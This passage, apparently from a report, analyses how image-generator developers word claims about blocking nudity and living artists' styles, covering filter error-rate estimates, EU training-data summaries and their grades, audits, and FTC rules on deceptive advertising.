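| Fewer pictures than requested, without a message | Probably the picture filter | It probably made a picture that a filter rejected, but the reason is unknown. |

Codes for blocked sexual pictures can therefore be evidence against "the model cannot make nudes", even if no nude ever reaches a user. One code isn't enough, because the filter may have flagged a harmless picture. A tester who knew the filter's error rates could estimate the share of sexual pictures from the share that it flagged:

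*share sexual = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

Suppose that the model makes 100 pictures and the filter flags 60 of them. If the filter catches 90% of sexual pictures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the estimate is

*(0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625*

or about 62 sexual pictures. Google publishes neither error rate. A tester could estimate false alarms by requesting ordinary portraits and counting the codes, but this would probably give too low a figure, since a harmless picture made from a suggestive prompt is more likely to look sexual to a filter.

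This evidence depends on Google assigning the codes correctly and documenting them accurately.

### Why outside results lose their value

If a model generates a nude in March, that image still shows in December that the March version could make one. But a thousand March tests that produced no nudes are weak evidence about the December version, because the company may have loosened a filter or replaced the model since then.

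Companies don't always announce such changes. Midjourney says in its public training summary that its model "is continuously trained" and that further fine-tuning may appear in new versions. A tester should therefore record the prompt, result, date, version and product, since app and API safeguards can differ.

The companies' terms also make tests harder to carry out and repeat. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing and Midjourney bans attempts to create adult content, so a researcher who breaks these rules may lose their account before collecting enough results. Researchers who follow the rules can report only what turns up by accident, and Midjourney asks users to delete accidental nudes, which removes the evidence.

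### Who decides whether a style matches

People can disagree about whether a picture is in a particular painter's style, so a company could dispute almost any picture that a tester offers as a counterexample.

A panel of viewers helps only if the tester gives them something to compare. In Gandikota and colleagues' study, viewers rated the unedited model's imitations about as highly as real works by similar artists, so they may have been responding to features that several artists shared.

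A fairer test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the artists, the prompts and the score that will count as a match before making any pictures.
2. Generate pictures with and without each artist's name in the prompt.
3. Mix them with real works by that artist and by similar artists.
4. Have people who know the artist's work rate all of them without knowing where each came from.

If the pictures made using the artist's name score close to the artist's own works and well above the similar artists' works, the model has probably imitated the style. The company could still object to the cut-off score, but it could no longer dismiss the result as one person's impression.

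A claim that a system declines requests naming living artists is easier to test, since the tester can count refusals without judging any pictures. However, ChatGPT's instructions in 2023 were to replace an artist's name with a description, and a user who received a picture could not tell whether the name had reached the image model.

An outsider can confirm without such a test that Midjourney wants its models to learn styles. Midjourney says in its California document that it selects training data so that the model can learn "visual patterns, artistic styles" and how pictures relate to text.

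### What the EU requires developers to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose AI model. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the EU market when it began.

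The template has three parts:

1. General information, including the kinds of data and their approximate size. For images there are three ranges, and the highest is "more than 1 billion".
2. Data sources, including public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and AI-generated data.
3. Data processing, including how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

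These answers are of little use for checking a claim about nudity. The Commission asks about content that is illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. A developer can complete the form properly without saying whether it removed lawful nudes, how many explicit pictures a filter missed or what share of the data it removed.

Artists get somewhat more information, because developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content crawled from them (smaller companies may list fewer). An illustrator whose portfolio site appeared on that list would learn that the developer had probably trained on their work. But a small portfolio site is unlikely to be in the top 10%, and the European Commission does not require a list of individual works. If a rightsholder asks whether a developer took content from an unlisted site,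 the Commission recommends, but does not require, that the developer answer.

### How researchers graded the summaries

All five companies have published a summary that covers at least one image model. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab grade the summaries they find on a scale from A+ to F. The grades for the five companies are those listed there at the beginning of December 2026.

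| Company | Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, whose summary also covers image models | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT Images 2.0 | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |

The researchers were still grading OpenAI's summary for one version of Images 2.5. They also found no summary for 46 models that they thought needed one, including two Google image models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast. They call that analysis preliminary, so Google may have published a summary that they missed or may not have needed one yet.

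In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) use 242 measures to grade developers' summaries of their training data on transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. The grades assess the summary, not the developer's filters, so a developer with a poor nudity filter could earn an A+ by describing its data well.

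Adobe received 71.79% for transparency and 82.38% for usefulness. AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* calls Adobe's summary "generally high-quality", although the summary is missing a field and has some information in the wrong section.

Midjourney's answers show why its grades are low. Where the template calls for domain names such as "example.com", Midjourney gives ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". These are only the endings of web addresses, so an artist can't tell which websites Midjourney used. Midjourney also doesn't name its crawlers, writing that "deals are bound by confidentiality obligations", so website owners don't know which crawlers to block.

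The summary is still an improvement. The earlier *Midjourney Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave Midjourney zero for explaining how it acquired its data. The summary at least lists crawled, licensed, user-provided and AI-generated material as sources.

Microsoft names its crawler, Bingbot, but describes the main websites it crawls only by type (such as image hosts and online shops) and country code. As of August 2026, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

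The same researchers complain that the summaries are hard to find and sometimes cover too many models at once. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page titled *EU AI Act*, but the researchers did not find them in its model documentation. Google uses one document for a whole family of models, so it is hard to tell what data went into an image generator.

### What the EU can now enforce

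Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A whistleblower could know whether a company ever ran the filter it describes, which no user can observe.

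More than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name them, so it is unclear whether they included any of the five image developers.

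These powers give a training summary more weight than an advertisement, because a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. But the AI Office says it will not check whether a developer used particular works. The Commission's notice also does not commit it to testing whether a model can draw a nude or imitate a painter.

### Evidence from lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. This evidence can include material that users don't see, such as training data, internal test results and messages about how a filter works. For example, the protocol in the studios' case against Midjourney lets the studios' experts examine the company's training data.

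Even if the experts counted the explicit pictures in that data, they could not calculate what share a filter had caught:

*share caught = explicit pictures removed / (explicit pictures removed + explicit pictures left in)*

The protocol covers the pictures that Midjourney used in training, so the experts could learn only how many were left in. They would also need the pictures that Midjourney collected and then removed.

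Discovery also requires a legal claim. Copyright doesn't protect style, so a painter who objects only to imitation may never get far enough in court to demand a company's list of blocked names. Even when a company hands over evidence, the court may keep it confidential, and a settlement can end the case before the public learns anything.

### What an independent audit could settle

An auditor with access to the model could answer questions that discovery and outside testing leave open. The company wouldn't have to give away a copy of the weights, since the auditor could work on its computers. For a claim about nudity, the audit might include these steps:

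1. Record exactly which version of the model and filters the audit covers.
2. Run a set of test prompts with the filters off and count the nudes.
3. Run the same prompts with the filters on, to measure what the filters add.
4. Check a sample of the original data by hand, to find out how many explicit pictures the data filter missed.
5. If the company says that it removed nudity from the weights, try to bring it back with the methods researchers use on open-weight models.

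Within minutes, the second step could refute the claim that "the model cannot make nudes". If the model produced none, the audit would support the claim much better than a test by an outsider that also produced none, because no filter could have hidden the pictures. The audit still wouldn't prove the claim, because a prompt or method that the auditor didn't try might produce a nude.

OpenAI and Microsoft have already run some tests themselves, and an auditor could repeat them and publish the counts. Readers would also need to know who paid the auditor, who chose the prompts and whether the company could stop publication.

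In August, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how much access they give to external evaluators, according to Euractiv. Virkkunen linked those questions to security and safety, and did not mention artists' styles or adult nudity.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. If OpenAI published the prompts that got past its checks, people could use them to make forbidden pictures until OpenAI fixed the problem. A public test also becomes less useful, because developers can adjust a system to pass the specific prompts in it. A published list of blocked artists would show which artists are not blocked.

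The case for keeping the weights private is even stronger. Publishing them would make claims about the model easier to check, but anyone with a copy could run the model without its filters or train it further on explicit pictures.

Some secrets also belong partly to other companies. Microsoft says its data deals are covered by confidentiality terms, and that it will update its summary if both sides agree to make a partnership public. The European Commission accepts the need to protect trade secrets and requires less detail about licensed data than about public datasets. Lawsuits also give developers reason to be cautious, as Midjourney's experience with its nudity filter shows.

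These reasons apply much less to totals and plain descriptions. A company could say how many sexual prompts it tested, how many nudes its model made before the checks and how many harmless pictures the checks blocked, without showing anyone how to get past the checks. It could give the prompts to an auditor in confidence. OpenAI could also say whether Images 2.5 still refuses requests for living artists' styles, since it disclosed that refusal for two earlier models.

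## How wording makes a filter sound like removal

None of the five developers claims to have removed nudity or an artist's style from a model's weights. Some of their sentences can still give readers that impression. It depends mostly on four features of the wording:

- the subject, which can be the model, the system around it or the company
- the verb, such as "decline", "limit", "prevent" or "remove"
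- the scope, which can run from "some" to "all"
- the hedge, such as "designed to" or "help", which can turn a result into a goal

If a filter catches 95% of the explicit pictures a model makes, "Our system blocks most explicit pictures" is accurate. Someone summarizing that sentence carelessly could easily turn it into "Our model doesn't make explicit pictures", which is false because the model still makes them.

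The table applies the four features to wording from each company. OpenAI's two sentences come from its product pages *DALL·E 2* and *About DALL·E 3*. Google's comes from its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, and the rest come from documents described earlier.

| Wording | Subject | Verb | Scope | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "limited the ability for DALL·E 2 to generate" adult images | The company, acting on the model | Limited | Adult images, but by how much? | None |
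| DALL·E 3 "is designed to decline" requests for a living artist's style (OpenAI) | A name shared by a model and a product | Decline | All such requests | "Designed to" |
| Adobe has safeguards "to ensure Adobe Firefly models do not create" infringing content | The company's safeguards, acting on the models | Ensure | All infringing content | Only "to", which gives a purpose |
| "Sensitive content removal" (Microsoft) | None | Removal | Anything "sensitive" | None |
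| Gemini "should not generate" explicit sexual material (Google) | The app | Not generate | All such material | "Should" |
| Midjourney "will block some text and image inputs" | The company | Block | "Some" inputs | None |

### The model or the system

"DALL·E 3" can mean the trained model or the whole image product in ChatGPT. In its post about adding DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, OpenAI writes that it uses a "multi-tiered safety system to limit DALL·E 3's ability" to generate adult and other harmful images. It then describes safety checks on prompts and finished images. Those checks limit what users receive without changing what the model can generate, so OpenAI's sentence describes them accurately only if "DALL·E 3" means the whole product.

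In the same post, OpenAI says it took steps to "limit the model's likelihood" of imitating living artists. This claim is easier to defend, because if ChatGPT refuses a request, the request never reaches the model, and the model makes such pictures less often without any change to its weights.

Adobe's sentence has a similar problem. It refers to what Firefly's "models" create, but two of the four stages it lists are "at prompt" and "during output". A check on the output can act only after the model has created something, so it may keep an infringing picture from the customer but can't stop the model from making one.

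### "Remove", "limit" and "minimize"

"Remove" is a clear verb if the sentence also says what the company removed and from where. Google DeepMind's Imagen 4 card meets this standard because it lists image removal as a step in processing training data.

Microsoft's heading "Sensitive content removal" doesn't specify what the content is removed from. Below it, Microsoft says that its classifiers filter the training data and also "add additional safety guardrails to the front-end user experience" in products that use the model. Those guardrails might block a prompt or withhold a picture, but they remove nothing from the data or the weights. The heading also appears in a list of Microsoft's reasons for choosing its training data, where few readers would expect a product filter to be described.

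The phrase "limited the ability" is harder to judge. OpenAI used nearly the opposite words in its risk document for DALL·E 2, writing that despite the data filter, the model "maintains the ability to generate" nudity and sexual content. *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, an essay on a personal website, quotes the passage. Both statements can be true, because a model can get worse at drawing something and still be able to draw it. A reader who saw only the product page would not have learned that the model could still generate this content.

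OpenAI also writes on the product page that it "minimized DALL·E 2's exposure to these concepts" by removing "the most explicit content" from the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures, but it claims an effect on whole concepts. "These concepts" refers to violent, hateful and adult images, while OpenAI's detailed post about the filter covers only sexual content and graphic violence. OpenAI may have filtered hateful pictures separately, as it did with some hate symbols for DALL·E 3.

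In one respect, though, OpenAI undersold its work, since its strict DALL·E 2 filter went well beyond "the most explicit content".

### Goals that sound like results

Adobe says it deploys safeguards "to ensure" that Firefly's models don't infringe copyright. Grammatically, this only states a purpose, so it stays true even if a model does infringe. But many readers will take it as a guarantee because "ensure" is such a strong verb. On a later version of the page, Adobe says it developed Firefly "to prevent it from creating" infringing content, which also states a purpose but can read as a guarantee.

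"Designed to decline" is a more visible hedge, and Google's wording is even more cautious. Google DeepMind says in its image model cards that its safety policies "aim to prevent" sexually explicit content, and Google describes guidelines "designed to limit what outputs Gemini should generate" in an overview of Gemini.

A company can also hedge so much that readers learn little. In the Imagen 4 card, Google DeepMind writes that the measures it applies after training "may include production filtering to minimize harmful outputs". Google knew whether its products filtered Imagen 4's images and could have said so.

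### What the companies could have written

The table gives the strongest version of each claim that the company's own documents support.

| Company and product | Supported version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, DALL·E 2 | We removed pictures that our classifiers flagged as sexual or violent from the training data. This probably makes explicit pictures less common, but DALL·E 2 can still make them. |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 | ChatGPT should refuse requests for a living artist's style, and we block a list of names. The model can imitate some artists when a prompt names them. |
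| Adobe, Firefly | We choose our training data and run checks to reduce the risk of infringing pictures. Firefly may still make some. |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | We filter pictures that we class as sensitive out of the training data. Products that use the model have further safeguards. |
| Google, Gemini | Our policy is that Gemini should not make sexually explicit pictures, but it may sometimes do so. |
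| Midjourney | We automatically block some prompts and uploads. Forbidden pictures still appear occasionally. |

The DALL·E 2 version includes "probably" because OpenAI's evidence came from a comparison of two GLIDE models, and OpenAI published no figures for it. The Adobe version follows the company's legal definition of "commercially safe", under which Adobe promises only to try to reduce risk.

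Midjourney's original sentence needed the least work. "Some" and "inputs" already tell readers that the block is partial and applies to requests.

A company with test results can often say more than these versions do. Readers learn much more from the 0.7% rate of racy pictures in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 test than from the word "limit", and the figure doesn't imply that the problem is gone.

### How claims harden in retelling

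Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, states flatly that DALL·E 3 "refuses" living artists' styles. The statement appears in *DALL·E 3*, an entry in a guide to popular apps for parents and other users. The regulator dropped OpenAI's hedge and wrote about refusing images, where OpenAI wrote about requests. OpenAI's system card describes only a trigger and a list of names, and both act on requests.

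The regulator worded a second claim in the same entry more strongly than OpenAI did. OpenAI says DALL·E 3 has "mitigations to decline requests" for public figures by name, while the eSafety Commissioner writes that it "refuses" to generate them. The evidence for this claim is better. OpenAI used a language model to write 500 prompts asking for public figures, and none of the pictures from the launch version showed one. But the system could also rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, "Kim Jong-un" became "a political leader". "Refuses" therefore describes the outcome fairly well but not the mechanism, since a user whose prompt was rewritten could still receive a picture.

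The eSafety Commissioner was more careful in *Midjourney*, which attributes the ban on adult content to the company ("Midjourney says") and adds that moderation systems "try to enforce these rules". The difference may come from the companies' own wording. OpenAI's sentence already sounded like a description of what DALL·E 3 does, whereas Midjourney's was clearly a rule for users.

The eSafety Commissioner warns that its entries are for information only and are not assessments. This warning makes the mistake less serious, but a parent or an artist may still trust a regulator's sentence more than an advertisement.

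News sites made similar changes:

- On 21 September 2023, PetaPixel's *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023) told readers that OpenAI "says that DALL-E 3 will not generate" images in a living artist's style. OpenAI had only said what it designed the product to do.
- Futurism quoted OpenAI's claims about DALL·E 2 accurately and then explained them as "you won't get any explicit content", unless somebody found a workaround. It also said that it was hard to know how effective the measures were.
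- In January 2026, Android Central's *Google's Nano Banana Pro hits key milestone* (2026) reported that Google's policy guidelines "prevent Gemini from generating" explicit material. Google had written that Gemini should not generate it.

Google's overview of Gemini gave Android Central some encouragement to use this kind of wording. It refers to the "rare case where our guidelines prevent Gemini from responding". A guideline can't prevent a response until the company trains a model or builds a filter to apply it.

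Reporters sometimes worded a developer's claim more strongly than the developer had, even alongside evidence of its limits. The Star's *Dall-E 3 is so good it's stoking an artist revolt* (2023), a Bloomberg story, states that the tool "will not create images in the style of living artists", then adds in the same sentence that detailed descriptions can produce images that evoke certain styles. Reid Southen, a concept artist who worked on *The Hunger Games*, told Bloomberg that it felt "like a charade".

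An article can repeat a developer's claim without making it stronger, even in a headline. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 AI image generator* said in its full headline that the generator "isn't allowed to copy a living artist's style by name". The words "by name" keep the most important limit. Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior* reported Google's admission that it is "tricky" to make Gemini follow its guidelines. These few examples don't show how often articles drop the hedges.

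### The case for the developers

Developers can fairly reply that they publish the limits themselves. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI acknowledges that the model can imitate some artists. It also says it is "not able to anticipate all permutations that may occur", though this refers to copyright and trademarks rather than nudity or style. In its 2022 DALL·E 2 post, OpenAI says that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it, and that each of its measures "still has room to improve".

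Google goes further by warning, on the same page as its guidelines, that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", especially when prompts are challenging. Google probably wouldn't include this warning if it wanted people to believe its block was perfect.

The developers also have a good argument for the filters. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the prompt and picture checks together missed far fewer forbidden pictures than either would have missed alone. For someone who uses a closed generator, the pictures that get through matter more than whether the weights still hold the ability to make them. OpenAI's "multi-tiered safety system" is therefore a reasonable defence, though the word "ability" is the weak point in its sentence.

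The argument that short product pages have to simplify is less convincing. OpenAI's sentence about living artists has 19 words, while a more informative one could have 15: "ChatGPT should refuse requests for living artists' styles, although DALL·E 3 can imitate some artists."

Product pages have to leave out some details, such as a filter's false positive rate, but stating that the model can still make the pictures the filter blocks would prevent most misreadings. OpenAI included this fact in the DALL·E 3 system card but left it off the *About DALL·E 3* page, which many more people were likely to read.

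### False, misleading or misread

A statement is false if it conflicts with the facts on every fair reading. A literally true statement can still mislead people. In other cases, the wording is fine and readers add their own assumptions.

None of the six developer statements is clearly false. Adobe's would be false if "ensure" meant "guarantee", because Adobe claims only a reduced risk in its legal document, but the sentence can also express a goal. Two of the retellings are less accurate. Android Central's claim that the guidelines "prevent" explicit material conflicts with Google's warning, and PetaPixel reported a promise that OpenAI had not made.

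OpenAI's passage about DALL·E 2 and Microsoft's heading are better described as true but misleading. OpenAI did reduce the explicit material in the training data, and probably the model's ability to draw it as well. But nothing in the passage indicates that the model could still make such pictures, which can lead readers to conclude that it couldn't, as in Futurism's "you won't get any explicit content." Microsoft did remove some pictures from its data, but it used the same heading for guardrails that remove nothing.

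DALL·E 3 is described as "designed to decline" certain requests. Readers who conclude that the model never learned the styles are mostly at fault, because people often decline to do things they are able to do. The same is true of readers who take "Gemini should not" to mean "Gemini cannot".

Blame is harder to assign when readers turn "designed to decline" into "declines", because OpenAI's hedge was accurate. But a regulator and two news outlets all dropped it and used an unqualified "refuses" or "will not", so OpenAI could have expected ordinary readers to do the same.

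### What consumer-protection law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. Its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, from late 2022, explains how FTC staff read advertisements. It is written for companies that sell health products and doesn't have the force of law, but it interprets general rules on deception, so it gives a fair idea of how the FTC might approach claims about an image generator.

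Companies must have adequate evidence for an objective claim, whether stated or implied, before they advertise it. If reasonable consumers could understand an advertisement in more than one way, the company needs evidence for each meaning.

The FTC also looks at what consumers understand, not what the company intended. "Designed to" describes an intention, but if reasonable readers take OpenAI's sentence to mean that DALL·E 3 usually declines these requests, OpenAI would need evidence that it does. The company has published no test of this refusal. However, the rule requires it to have evidence, not to publish it, so the lack of a published test doesn't show that it broke the law.

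The word "help" gives a company less protection than it might expect. FTC staff call vague qualifiers such as "may" and "helps" inadequate. BBB National Programs, which runs advertising self-regulation in the US, explains that consumers take "helps to" as a promise of some benefit, not as a serious disclaimer. OpenAI says its protections "help prevent" sexual deepfakes from reaching users. By this standard, it would need evidence of a real reduction, and its published block rates for sexual content offer at least some.

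Admitting the limits in another document may not be enough either. The FTC says that necessary online disclosures should be unavoidable, and people can avoid a disclosure behind a hyperlink. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 page has a link labelled "View risks and limitations", which matches the title of its risk document. If omitting the fact that the model could still make explicit images would make the page deceptive, a link would probably not fix it. FTC staff add that a disclosure has failed if "a significant minority" of consumers still take away the misleading claim.

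One of the FTC's examples resembles the difference between a filter and removal. A company advertises nasal strips that reduce the sound of snoring, and has good evidence that they do. But snoring can be a symptom of sleep apnea, a dangerous condition the strips don't treat. The advertisement is deceptive unless the company makes this clear, preferably right beside the claim in type of the same size. An output filter likewise reduces the explicit pictures people see without changing the model that makes them.

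The comparison is limited because untreated sleep apnea can be fatal, while a ChatGPT user may lose nothing if the model can make nudes that the filter reliably withholds. A claim is deceptive only if the misleading part is material, which roughly means that it matters to people's decisions. A parent probably cares how often explicit pictures get through, not which mechanism stops them. A business that buys Firefly to avoid lawsuits has an obvious reason to care whether Adobe's safeguards "ensure" what Adobe says they do.

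The FTC's guidance is harder to apply to artists, because it is about how advertisements affect consumers and an artist may not be a customer. A painter who believes that DALL·E 3 can't imitate living artists might see no need to opt out of training for OpenAI's future models, and that decision could matter a great deal to the painter.

The FTC applied the same principles to AI in a February 2023 blog post. It told companies to make accurate claims they can support and to disclose material limitations, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check*. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes that the evidence a company needs depends on the specific claim. By that logic, a company would need test results from its product to support "we block most explicit prompts," but it would have to test the model with its filters off to support "our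 model can't make explicit pictures."

The FTC also warned in the post that its technologists "can look under the hood" to see whether a product matches its advertising. The warning was about products that falsely claim to use AI, but an investigator could examine an image model the same way.
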